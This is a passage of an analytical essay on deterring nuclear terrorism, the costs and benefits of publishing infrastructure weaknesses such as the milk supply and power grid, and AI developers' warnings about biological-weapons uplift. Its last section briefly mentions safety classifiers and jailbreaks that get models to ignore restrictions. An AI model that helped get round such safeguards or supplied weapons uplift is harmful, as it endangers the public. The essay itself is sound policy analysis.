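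Michael Vickers, who made policy on special operations at the Pentagon, also wanted to reach recruiters, financiers and local protectors. But Trager and Zagorcheva point out that deterring particular people weakens a group only if it cannot easily replace them. A group can usually find another driver but would have much more trouble replacing someone who could steal or work with plutonium, so the approach suits a nuclear plot better than an ordinary bombing. The Indonesian microbiologist who refused to help Yazid Sufaat shows how much one refusal can matter when specialists are scarce, though there is no sign that an American message influenced that decision.

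Some of the methods were secret. Officials confirmed that the government planted bogus e-mails and website postings to spread distrust among militants. It also released captured material, including a letter in which a leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq apparently described his organisation as weak and demoralised. The letter was probably the better tool, because any official message faces a credibility problem and these discouraging words were al-Qaeda's own.

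### Dunn's question and the fear of failure

In *Can al Qaeda Be Deterred from Using Nuclear Weapons?* (2005), Lewis Dunn, a former American arms-control official, considered whether al-Qaeda would use a nuclear weapon if it had one. Dunn observed that most policymakers in the 1990s had doubted that terrorists would use such weapons, but by 2005 most assumed that al-Qaeda would use one soon after getting it. He examined that assumption by asking what conditions and calculations might shape the group's choice. He expected deterrence to contribute only "at the margin" of the wider campaign against terrorism.

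Because acquiring a nuclear weapon and using it are separate decisions, a government that fails to prevent the first can still try to influence the second. Al-Qaeda might have hesitated at that point, since its leaders, according to Salama and Hansell, first wanted weapons of mass destruction to deter an American attack. A group with a single bomb would lose that protection by using it.

A group that kept a nuclear bomb as a threat would also face difficulties. Jenkins asked in the 1970s what terrorists could demand with one. No government would agree to abolish itself, and freeing a few prisoners seems little to ask for with a nuclear weapon. If a government promised to change a policy, the group could not enforce the promise after surrendering the bomb, but would risk discovery or betrayal by keeping it. These difficulties are reasons not to seek a bomb, but a group that already had one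 might conclude that it should detonate it.

Fear of humiliation matters more for an attack that will probably fail. The simple model of an attacker's choice counts a failed attack as worth nothing, apart from what it cost to prepare. If failure also damages the group's reputation, the formula needs another term:

value = perceived chance of success × payoff − perceived chance of failure × reputation lost − cost

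In the earlier invented example, a public claim of ease raised the exotic method's value to 15, compared with 4 for the familiar one. Suppose that the group would also lose 13 units of reputation if an exotic attack failed, but none if a familiar attack failed. The exotic method's value is then 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 13 − 5 = 3.3, and the attacker goes back to the familiar method. The loss of 13 is much smaller than the payoff of 200, but it changes the attacker's choice because the attacker expects to fail nine times out of ten.

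Deterring a group with the prospect of an embarrassing failure works only if failure would embarrass it. Jenkins's point about the word "nuclear" is a serious difficulty, because if a bungled attack would terrify the public anyway, the group has less to fear from bungling it. Officials who said that a nuclear attack was likely were therefore working against colleagues who wanted al-Qaeda to expect disgrace. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Lute (2010), the deputy secretary of homeland security, told the Senate that her department aimed to make nuclear terrorism "prohibitively difficult". Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* quotes President Obama's warning that terrorists were determined "to buy, build or steal" a weapon and "would have no problem with using it". An attacker who had read Lute's statement could still find encouragement in Obama's.

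### The cancelled attack on the New York subway

When asked for evidence that the new approach worked, officials pointed Schmitt and Shanker to some older cases. The most striking came from the memoirs of George Tenet, the former CIA director, who wrote that authorities had been concerned about al-Qaeda plans to attack the New York subway with a chemical weapon in 2003. Zawahiri reportedly cancelled the attack because it "was not sufficiently inspiring to serve Al Qaeda's ambitions". Schmitt and Shanker add that he feared people would see it as a pale, even humiliating, successor to September 11.

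If the story is right, Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, gave up an attack because of how it would look, as the theory predicts. But neither of his two reasons is quite the expectation of failure that officials hoped to exploit. A plot that is "not sufficiently inspiring" is too small even if it works, and the humiliation would have come from the comparison with September 11. The account gives no sign that he expected the attack to fail. In terms of the model, he expected a low payoff and may not have doubted that the attack would succeed.

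A leader who drops a plot for being too small may look for a bigger one. Ridiculing al-Qaeda for feeble attacks could therefore encourage the mass killing that officials were trying to prevent, while persuading it that complicated attacks go wrong would not carry the same risk.

The cancellation also came too early to show that the campaign worked, since in 2003 the government's published position was still that deterrence would not work against terrorists. The story is third-hand, because the newspaper was summarising Tenet, who was reporting what the authorities believed about Zawahiri's reasons. A leader might also give a grand reason for dropping a plot that had run into practical trouble.

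### Ambiguity about defences

Attackers can also expect failure because they do not know what defences they will meet. In 2008, New York's police were sending as many as 100 officers twice a day to random places at random times to keep attackers uncertain.

Micah Lowenthal, who directed a National Research Council study of new radiation detectors for cargo, applied similar reasoning to nuclear smuggling. In *Testimony before the Committee on Homeland Security and Government Affairs* (2010), he warned that detectors at some ports and border crossings might send smugglers to unguarded ones, like "fortifying the locks on the front door but leaving the windows open". Yet screening only some containers could discourage smugglers if the detectors usually worked and nobody could predict which containers would escape them.

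His evidence was a study of car theft by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police track it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so thieves cannot avoid those cars and steal unprotected ones instead. Any deterrent effect should therefore benefit every car in the area. The company began in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so the economists could compare thefts as the system arrived in different places at different times.

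NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other things were changing in those cities too, so the study's estimate that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year is more useful. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) estimates that in high-crime areas an extra tracker's benefit to society is fifteen times its cost, and that the car's owner receives less than a tenth of the benefit.

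Boyd used this to argue for official discretion. He said that publishing the gaps in the detection system "guarantees that it will have little effect on the overall risk", and that deliberate ambiguity might deter terrorists from attempting a nuclear attack at all. Lowenthal was asking for a fuller analysis of whether the new detectors were worth buying, and had not gone as far as Boyd.

The argument depends on a contrast between hidden and visible protection, but the American study measured only hidden protection. Ayres and Levitt wrote that visible precautions "may" shift crime to other victims, and Lowenthal presented this possibility as a finding in testimony.

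Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, tested the other half more directly, using Ford's introduction of LoJack into certain new models in some Mexican states but not others. Thieves could tell from the model and the state which cars were likely to have a tracker. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, and 18 percent of that reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without the system. If port inspections had the same effect, publishing the detectors' locations would move some of the risk elsewhere, but far from all of it. Boyd's "guarantees" is therefore too strong, though the study supports his view that people who know where the protection is will look for targets without it.

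### How far car theft is a fair comparison

Car thieves steal repeatedly, so a small risk per theft adds up. If one car in fifty has a tracker, a workshop that dismantles fifty stolen cars a year has about a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker. A nuclear smuggler may make only one attempt in a lifetime, so a one-in-fifty risk of discovery would not accumulate, and detectors would have to catch a far larger share of shipments to have the same deterrent effect.

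LoJack also helped police catch thieves. Police recovered 95 percent of the stolen cars that had it, compared with roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall, and made arrests three times as often. The system led them to 53 illegal workshops in Los Angeles alone. Some of the fall in thefts must have come from putting thieves out of business rather than from uncertainty. A secretive government with poor detectors would get neither benefit for long, since ambiguity discourages people only while they believe the government has effective detectors.

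A thief who loses a car can take another tomorrow, but a group that loses its nuclear material may never get more, so even a moderate risk of discovery could matter a great deal to it. This difference favours Lowenthal's argument, but Lowenthal cautioned that the benefit "quickly evaporates" if smugglers can make several attempts at once. If inspectors catch 80 percent of shipments, a single shipment has a 20 percent chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of five gets through is 67 percent.

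Success also means different things in the two cases. Lowenthal counted deflecting attackers to overseas targets as a possible benefit of the detectors, but this would help the United States at the expense of cities without detectors. A terrorist who gives up on a nuclear attack also still has guns and explosives, so the finding that other crimes did not increase may not apply to nuclear terrorism.

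Some evidence suggests that terrorists read about gaps in defences. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate published an account of its attempt to bomb two cargo aircraft. Boyd notes that the account referred to an assessment of cargo inspection by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. But the group wrote the account for publication and may have found the assessment after choosing its method. Boyd also concedes that since 2001 people have described weaknesses in countless targets that terrorists have not exploited.

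Silence about weaknesses also has drawbacks. In 2003 the same agency reported weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. The regulator still had not fixed them four years later, when a second investigation forced it to suspend the programme. Boyd uses the case to show how slowly publicity works, but the regulator probably would not have acted sooner if nobody had said anything. The hearing at which Lowenthal testified let senators question an expensive purchase, but it also led the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation to announce that the United States was "woefully vulnerable".

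The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) identified a way to keep attackers uncertain that depends less on secrecy. If detectors keep improving, a group planning an attack years ahead cannot know what it will face, even if it has read every report on the current equipment.

### Whether the messages changed a decision

No public evidence shows that an American message led a terrorist to abandon a nuclear plan. Officials told Schmitt and Shanker that they had achieved several successes, but that many involved classified programmes. They admitted that it was hard to prove what part the new methods had played. Vickers said, "We have not deterred terrorists from their intention to do us great harm." He hoped to restrict their means instead.

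The absence of nuclear terrorism doesn't settle the question either. Jenkins remarked on it in 1977, three decades before the campaign. The same things that restrained terrorists then, perhaps a shortage of nuclear material or fear of alienating their supporters, may have continued to restrain them.

The religious argument, at least, seems to have reached its intended audience. By early 2008, a longtime associate of Zawahiri had written a book renouncing violent jihad, and American officials were looking for ways to amplify such voices without revealing their involvement. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen told Kanani in *A Career U.S. Intelligence Officer on Al Qaeda, Nuclear Terrorism* that in the same year Zawahiri published an exhaustive religious justification for al-Qaeda's use of weapons of mass destruction. Zawahiri evidently thought that other Muslims' objections needed an answer.

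## Publishing a vulnerability: the milk supply and the power grid

The government owns the detectors that Boyd wanted officials to keep quiet about, but companies own most of the things a terrorist might attack in the United States. These companies may not pay for better security unless somebody makes them. Researchers and journalists who publish a company's weak points hope to pressure it into improving its security, but an attacker can read what they publish. Americans argued over whether to publish such information about the milk supply in 2005 and the electricity grid in 2014.

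### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, who teaches management science at Stanford, had already modelled anthrax and smallpox attacks when he began studying the milk supply with a doctoral student, Yifan Liu. Their *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply* (2005) follows milk from the cow to the consumer and estimates how many people would suffer if somebody poisoned the supply of a single processing plant. The estimate was alarming, but according to Rigoglioso (2005), who described the work for Stanford's business school, Wein thought routine testing would add only about one cent to the price of a half-gallon. He also wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make its voluntary security guidelines compulsory.

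The government had plenty of notice. In September 2004 Wein presented his findings to the assistant secretary responsible for public health preparedness and to officials from the Department of Homeland Security. He also met with the White House and the dairy industry that autumn, according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services then asked to see the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing and assumed that nobody objected. But "it was clear the dairy people were nervous," he said in Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*.

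The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper in late May 2005. Shortly before publication, Stewart Simonson, the health department's assistant secretary for public health preparedness, asked the academy to hold it, calling it "a road map for terrorists". In his letter, which HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes, he objected to "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes" and to the precision of the figures. Given his position, he had apparently heard the findings eight months earlier. His department could not order a delay because the research was not classified.

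By then a delay could protect only the details, because Wein had already made his case that May in a *New York Times* opinion article, which Stanford summarised as *From "cow to consumer," milk supply needs better security, says Wein*. The government's objection also drew more attention to the story, much as its lawsuit against the *Progressive* had done for the hydrogen bomb article. More than 500 newspapers eventually covered the milk story.

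Academy and government officials met to discuss the paper, and the academy published it on 28 June. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal had made no substantive changes. In an accompanying editorial, Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued that a terrorist could already find everything useful in the paper through "a simple Google search", and that publication would help defenders. He had learned at the meeting that dairies had improved pasteurisation since 2001, so the country might be safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. But many of the guidelines were still voluntary, and Alberts thought an informed public and state governments could help get every plant to follow them.

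The news about pasteurisation weakened the arguments both for and against publication. If most plants had already dealt with the problem, the paper would be of little use to a terrorist, but there would also be little left for public pressure to fix. The health department still objected, and its spokesman said that the consequences "could be dire" and that the department, rather than the academy, would have to deal with them.

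In a rejoinder on the Federation of American Scientists website, the writers took a third position. They denied that the paper was a road map and called it a mathematical model built on "a thin supposition regarding what terrorists can do". Wein and Liu had written that terrorists would need to obtain enough of the toxin, "and this may well be possible". Milton Leitenberg, who also doubted the reports about al-Qaeda's laboratory, disputed that claim of feasibility in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, part of the published record of a workshop. Simonson and Alberts argued mainly about technical details, but an amateur might have found more encouragement in the suggestion that the hardest step was manageable.

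### What the dairy industry did

Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association told the same workshop that the threat was not new, since government scientists had studied it in the 1950s and the FDA had raised it with the industry in 2002. In Dairy Foods' *Committed to Security* (2005), three trade groups said that dairies had since, "without fanfare", introduced tamper-evident seals on milk tankers, restricted access to plants, and added safeguards to pasteurisation that "eliminate" the danger Wein described.

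If that is right, a private warning from a regulator had achieved most of what Wein hoped for from publishing. The trade groups had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, and Alberts's remark about the guidelines suggests that some plants had not followed them. But David Acheson, who ran food defence at the FDA, also credited the improvements to a restricted government report from 2004 and to continuing talks with the industry. He noted that the FDA had no authority to regulate the security of food, so it could not compel a reluctant company.

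Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* reported that Wein wanted to nudge the food industry into acting. It is hard to tell whether he succeeded. In July 2005 federal agencies launched a programme in which food companies volunteered for joint assessments of their weak points, but the agencies must have planned it before the paper came out. Later that year, according to Food Safety Magazine, federal money went towards a model system for tracking milk in transit.

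The compulsory rules that Wein wanted arrived eleven years later. FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) set out requirements for preventing attacks meant to cause widespread harm. They apply to 3,400 companies with 9,800 facilities, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*. The requirements cover milk processors but not dairy farms, although Congress had specifically allowed the agency to include farms, as Dairy Foods pointed out. Wein's paper may have helped to keep attention on the subject, but a rule that took eleven years and left out the farms is weak evidence that publicity forced the government to act.

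Secrecy had a drawback in this case too. Detlefsen complained that Wein had estimated the effect of pasteurisation from research on other foods, and that two studies of milk itself showed much better protection. He added, "in fairness to Wein," that neither study was publicly available. The government and the industry had therefore withheld the evidence most likely to discourage an attacker, and Wein, who had no access to it, had published a more frightening estimate. Releasing the studies might have shown attackers which safeguard they had to get around, but it would also have given them a reason to expect failure.

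### The race to find weaknesses

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, used the milk dispute to work out when a government should release information that might help terrorists. They found that most writers on the subject counted either the harm of openness or the harm of secrecy, and seldom compared the two.

The two political scientists distinguish general information from target-specific information. General information is data that somebody can analyse to find a weakness nobody has noticed, such as the published facts about milk processing that Wein and Liu used. Target-specific information, such as the location of a store of dangerous chemicals, describes a weakness that the government already knows about.

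In Shapiro and Siegel's model, releasing general information speeds up two searches for the same limited set of weaknesses, one by the government and one by the terrorists. The government fixes what it finds. The terrorists keep looking for a better target, but searching costs them money, and the longer they search, the more weaknesses the government repairs. At some point they stop and attack the best target they have found.

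A simplified version shows what matters. For any one weakness,

chance that attackers reach it first = attackers' speed ÷ (attackers' speed + defenders' speed)

where the defenders' speed includes the time they take to make repairs. Suppose that defenders are nine times as fast. Attackers then reach the weakness first 1 time in 10. If releasing data doubles both speeds, the chance remains 10 percent. If it triples the defenders' speed and doubles the attackers', the chance falls to 2 ÷ 29, or about 7 percent. If it triples the attackers' speed and only doubles the defenders', the chance rises to 3 ÷ 21, or about 14 percent. The fact that data would help terrorists is therefore not enough to justify withholding it, because it may help defenders more.

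Shapiro and Siegel think it usually does, because a government can draw on universities, companies and its own analysts, while a small underground group can do almost no research. They make an exception for larger groups with a safe haven, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s.

Their best example is another of Wein's studies. He and Manas Baveja used performance data that a federal agency had put on its website to examine the fingerprint checks meant to keep known terrorists out of the United States. They found a way to defeat the checks, and a change that would improve the system even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The government was adopting a version of the change when Shapiro and Siegel wrote. The system's managers had never thought of the problem, so they would not have known which outside experts to consult or what data to give them.

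In the model, the terrorists are a single group that is already searching. Zawahiri's account of how al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons suggests that publicity can also start a search. In the example, release lowered the attackers' chance from 10 to 7 percent. If the publicity also brings in a second group that searches as fast as the first, the chance becomes 4 ÷ 31, or about 13 percent, and release has done harm. A table of fingerprint-reader performance is less likely to bring in a second group than a newspaper article about poisoned milk, even though both contain general information.

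### When the government already knows the weakness

For a weakness that officials have already found, publication has two opposing effects. It makes attackers more likely to know about the weakness, and it may make an attack less likely to succeed, because the owner improves the defences. If attackers strike whenever they know of it, then

expected harm = chance that attackers know × chance that the attack succeeds × damage

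The figures below are invented and set the damage at 100.

| Weakness | Chance that attackers know | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure and unpublished | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Obvious but unpublished | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Published, and the owner improves the defences | 1 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Published, and the owner does nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 80 |

Publishing the obvious weakness reduces expected harm from 72 to 30, while publishing the obscure one raises it from 8 to 30. With these figures, publication helps if the chance that attackers already know is above 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent. But if the owner does nothing in response, publication cannot help, even if the weakness was obvious.

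Shapiro and Siegel argue that private owners often need outside pressure to spend enough on security. A company whose chemical plant is attacked will pay to repair the plant, but probably not for all the medical care, cleanup and lost business in the surrounding area, so it spends less on security than the public would want. Regulators do not always correct this. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the list of threats that guards at nuclear power plants must be able to defeat, it left out some weapons because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Public reports by congressional auditors later helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

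The law professor Laura Donohue, whom Boyd quotes, makes the same argument about milk, water, bridges and hospitals. If nobody is allowed to discuss their weaknesses, she writes, governments and companies "come under less pressure to alter behavior". Shapiro and Siegel acknowledge in a footnote that the pressure sometimes lasts only until the public loses interest. They see less reason to publicise weaknesses in federal property, since senior officials can share the information privately and order repairs.

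Publishing a weakness at one site can also lead terrorists to switch to another target, so the government might do better to say nothing if it values their second choice more than the first.

In the milk case, Shapiro and Siegel thought the health department's objection made sense only if officials knew that the industry had left the weaknesses open, which would itself have been a reason to publish. That claim is too strong, because Simonson could have believed that most plants were safe and still have worried about the rest, or about an amateur who would try and fail. But Shapiro and Siegel are right that the case for publishing depends on how much remained unfixed. Publishing was sensible if many plants were ignoring the guidelines, and achieved little if Detlefsen's account was accurate.

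### What officials told Shapiro and Siegel

Secrecy increased greatly in the United States after 2001, and Shapiro and Siegel wanted to know whether officials had considered its drawbacks. They sent a survey to 510 graduates of a homeland security programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, and 186 federal, state, local and industry officials answered.

Two-thirds of those surveyed said officials used labels restricting unclassified information more than they had in 2000. Yet 60 percent thought the changes in information control had either reduced the public's safety from terrorism or made no difference to it. In the model, openness becomes more attractive when defenders have more resources and when terrorists already know more. In the survey, 97 percent said resources had grown, and 79 percent said terrorists knew more about potential American targets. Asked about a hypothetical weakness,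 91 percent would give at least a little weight to the possibility that independent analysts might help reduce it.

Shapiro and Siegel concluded that officials were either not weighing these factors properly or worrying about blame. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since 53 percent thought a political backlash "very likely" if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then attacked. An official who keeps quiet about a weakness is less likely to face blame, even if silence is the reason nobody fixed it. One local official complained that he often could not get the sensitive details he needed to plan for emergencies, though their absence "would not discourage a terrorist".

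The survey measures what officials believed, and few of them can have known what terrorists knew. The 60 percent also combines people who thought secrecy did harm with people who thought it made no difference. The respondents had chosen to take an advanced course on security, so they may have thought about the question more carefully than their colleagues. They still disagreed about how to balance secrecy and openness, and some favoured secrecy without reservation.

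### The substation attack and the leaked analysis

In April 2013 somebody fired a rifle at an electricity substation in California and badly damaged it. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took almost a month.

The grid's weakness had been public since at least 1990, when Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a report on sabotage of the grid. The National Research Council completed another in 2007, which the Department of Homeland Security classified and did not release until November 2012. The attack came five months after that release, but there is no evidence that the attacker had read the report. In 2015 a Homeland Security official said there was some indication that the attacker was an insider, who would not have needed a report to learn about substations.

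At first, officials dealt with the attack mostly in private. Federal agencies briefed utilities, and Jon Wellinghoff, who then chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, briefed other parts of the government. His staff analysed what would happen if attackers disabled several important substations. After leaving office, Wellinghoff decided to speak publicly because he thought utilities were still protecting critical sites poorly. The *Wall Street Journal* published a long account of the attack in early February 2014. Within days, four senators asked the commission whether the grid needed compulsory security rules. On 7 March, the commission ordered the organisation that writes grid standards to propose such rules within 90 days.

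Less than a week later the *Journal* reported the leaked staff analysis, which found that the loss of a small number of substations could black out most of the country. The newspaper did not name the sites. Cheryl LaFleur, the commission's acting chair, credited it for that but called the publication of other sensitive information "highly irresponsible". She said it gave people who wished to do harm a "roadmap". Simonson had made the same complaint about the milk paper. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the commission should have classified at least one presentation of the analysis. In 2015 Congress added protections against disclosing such information.

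The commission approved the security standard in November 2014. It requires grid owners to identify the substations whose loss could destabilise a wide area, get an outside party to check their assessment, and prepare a security plan for each site.

The grid case is better evidence than the milk case that publicity can make private owners act. Almost ten months of private briefings had produced no compulsory rule, but the commission ordered one about a month after the *Journal*'s first article. The attack might eventually have led to a standard anyway, but national attention evidently sped it up. The leaked analysis deserves much less credit because it came out after the order, though it may have made it harder for utilities to weaken the standard while drafting it.

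The pressure had limits. The utility that owned the damaged substation promised to spend $100 million on security over three years, but in August 2014 burglars got into the same site and stole construction equipment. Shapiro and Siegel wrote in 2010 that a series of articles had persuaded the industry to get serious about stockpiling spare parts for substations, but in 2015 Congress was still asking for a plan for a national reserve of them. The standard covers only the most important sites. In December 2022 an attack on smaller substations, which it apparently did not cover, cut power to about 45,000 customers.

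The *Journal*'s first article described a weakness that at least one attacker had already exploited, in an industry that had been slow to respond. Shapiro and Siegel favour release under these conditions. The second article withheld the names of the sites, so it probably did little to help attackers find one. It would mainly have raised the payoff an attacker expected. Somebody who had thought of an attack on a substation as a local nuisance could now read that the federal government believed a few such attacks might black out the country. The model leaves out this effect, because in it release can change only whether attackers know about a target and how well defenders protect it.

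### Whether later plotters cited the publicity

Several groups of American extremists have since planned attacks on the grid. In *Mayhem, Murder, and Misdirection* (2022), a George Washington University study, Krill and Clifford counted 13 white supremacists whom federal prosecutors charged with planning attacks on the energy sector between 2016 and 2022. Prosecutors charged 11 of them after 2020. If the 2014 articles had directly inspired a wave of plots, it would presumably have come sooner.

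The clearest link to the California attack comes from the case of a neo-Nazi group that included former marines. According to the Justice Department, its members "critically reviewed at length" an earlier attack on the grid by an unknown group, and the description matches the California attack. But the department does not say that the attack gave them the idea. They were also studying an actual attack rather than an expert's warning that one was possible, so the case is more like that of the hijackers who copied one another in the early 1970s.

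A man charged in Tennessee in November 2024 had also researched earlier attacks on substations, according to prosecutors. He concluded that the method used in them would not do enough damage and chose a different one. Reports of disappointing results seem to have discouraged him from using the same method, but not from targeting a substation.

In 2022, three men pleaded guilty in Ohio to a plot to attack the power grid, which one of them had proposed in an online chat in 2019. They hoped a blackout lasting months would lead to a race war. The Justice Department did not say in its summary where the idea came from.

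In the Baltimore case, Brandon Russell, the founder of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, planned with Sarah Beth Clendaniel to attack the electricity supply around the city. Clendaniel told an informant that the attack "would completely destroy this whole city". She pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison that August.

Prosecutors said that Russell had shared links to public maps of infrastructure and explained how a limited attack could cause a "cascading failure". The maps are general information that helps attackers as well as engineers. The phrase "cascading failure" resembles the main finding of the leaked analysis, but the resemblance is weak evidence that Russell got the idea there. Engineers use the phrase routinely, and a cascading failure in 2003 had already cut power to 50 million people. Russell's interest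 also predated the plot, since a former roommate told police in 2017 that Russell had talked about attacking power lines.

In announcing these four cases, the Justice Department mentioned neither the *Journal* nor the federal analysis. The announcements summarise much longer court files, so either publication could still have influenced the plotters. If a plotter repeated a distinctive figure from the analysis, that would be stronger evidence of influence than talk of cascading failures.

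Extremist propaganda is a more likely immediate source of plotters' ideas. In 2024 prosecutors charged two alleged leaders of the Terrorgram Collective, an online white supremacist network whose publications encouraged attacks on infrastructure. Its writers could have taken ideas from the press and passed them on to people who never read the original articles. If so, the publicity would have had an effect even if no plotter cited it.

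### The claim that attackers already know

People who publish a weakness often say that terrorists would have thought of it anyway. Alberts said something similar about the milk paper. Boyd cites a writer for *Slate* who described a gap in airport security and added that any competent terrorist had "realized it a long time ago".

Alberts's version of the defence shows only that terrorists could have found the information, but in Shapiro and Siegel's model, what matters is whether they already had it. Their rough test is whether an outsider can easily see the weakness, and by that test substations and milk tankers are poor candidates for secrecy. But people can drive past a substation every day without thinking of it as a target. Boyd points out that thinking of an attack is part of the work of planning one, and that somebody who gathers scattered facts from the internet may produce something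 more dangerous than any one of them. Zawahiri's memo is also evidence against the defence.

Detlefsen thought this defence took too narrow a view of who a terrorist might be. He wanted to include "misguided or mentally ill citizens", and he worried about copycats, such as the callers who imitated *The Doomsday Flight*. Amateurs like these may never have done the research themselves, but they are also less able to carry out a difficult attack. His argument is therefore stronger for a weakness that anyone could exploit than for one that requires a rare poison.

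The best evidence for publishing is Boyd's concession that terrorists have not exploited countless publicised weaknesses. A sniper attack terrified Washington in 2002, but no similar attack had followed there eight years later, and the few plots he reviewed needed no special insight into security gaps. Evidence from food attacks suggests why. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) collected cases from 1946 to mid-2015 and found that opportunity, particularly access to a dangerous substance, was the key to most of them. An article about a weak point in the milk supply does not provide that access.

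Boyd nevertheless wants people to judge the danger in advance rather than rely on recent experience, because a single spectacular attack could overturn the record. He has a point about rare events, since even if writers publicised 300 weaknesses and attackers exploited none, the true chance of exploitation could still be as high as about 1 percent for each. That might be too high if one of the attacks would kill thousands. But if no number of harmless disclosures can count against his view, it is hard to see what evidence could. The record at least makes it unlikely that attackers routinely take their plans from published weaknesses.

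Boyd, Shapiro and Siegel all believe that a large, educated society can think of more ways to attack itself than a terrorist group can. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that the government should release data so that outsiders find the weaknesses first. Boyd concludes that outsiders should show some restraint in publishing what they find, because terrorists might never have thought of it. Both conclusions can be right if the government releases the data and outsiders withhold the most dangerous results.

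Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public information to map the fibre-optic cables that American businesses depend on. When he and a research partner showed the map to technology chiefs from financial firms, somebody suggested not letting them leave with it. At the government's urging, the university allowed them to publish only general summaries. Boyd takes this as a sign that people can protect sensitive findings without a law. Shapiro and Siegel cite the same research as an argument for openness, because it identified cheap ways to make the network more resilient.

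## AI companies' warnings that their models could help make biological weapons

Since May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of the AI models behind chatbots, have warned the public several times that their models may be able to help people make biological weapons, or soon will be. They are warning about their own products, whereas the researchers and journalists in the disputes over milk and the power grid publicised weaknesses in other people's property. An attacker could conclude from these warnings that the people who know the technology best think making such weapons with its help is feasible.

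How much an AI model matters to an attacker depends on its uplift, which is the ability it adds beyond what other available sources give. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, though it may save them some time.

### What the companies claimed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The company wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy requires them for any model that it cannot place safely below a set level of ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic later called applying them "a precautionary decision" and cited the model's improving test results.

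An attacker who read the announcement closely would have learned little about the chance of success, because Anthropic did not claim to know that Opus 4 could help. A less careful reader might have reasoned that no company would build such protections for a harmless product. The announcement also contained the discouraging news that Anthropic had installed classifiers, which are automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and was running a bounty programme for finding ways around them. But Anthropic expected people to keep discovering new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

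OpenAI gave a more definite warning the next month. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach a level it calls "High", at which a model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The first model OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released that July, according to the company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

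A novice could take this to mean that a suitable tool was coming. OpenAI said that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but that such barriers "are not absolute". It also conceded that its tests rested on assumptions that were hard to check. It told users that it might suspend their accounts for dangerous requests and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

The most widely quoted claim is that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures". It comes from the open letter in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which appeared late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with scientists and former officials. They asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic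 DNA to check their orders and customers. The sentence after the claim about virologists acknowledges that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed", but the signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode in the future.

The comparison with virologists is based on answers to questions. An attacker who concluded from it that a chatbot could replace a virologist would be overlooking the virologist's tacit knowledge, which such answers don't capture. The letter's signatories also briefly attempt dissuasion, writing that awareness of traceability "itself deters misuse".

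By then Anthropic was assessing its models against two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is probably the most alarming statement either company has made on the subject, though it concerns attackers who already have money and staff.

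The company placed Claude Opus 5.5 on the same side of both thresholds that September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its testing, says it had weaknesses that "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2.

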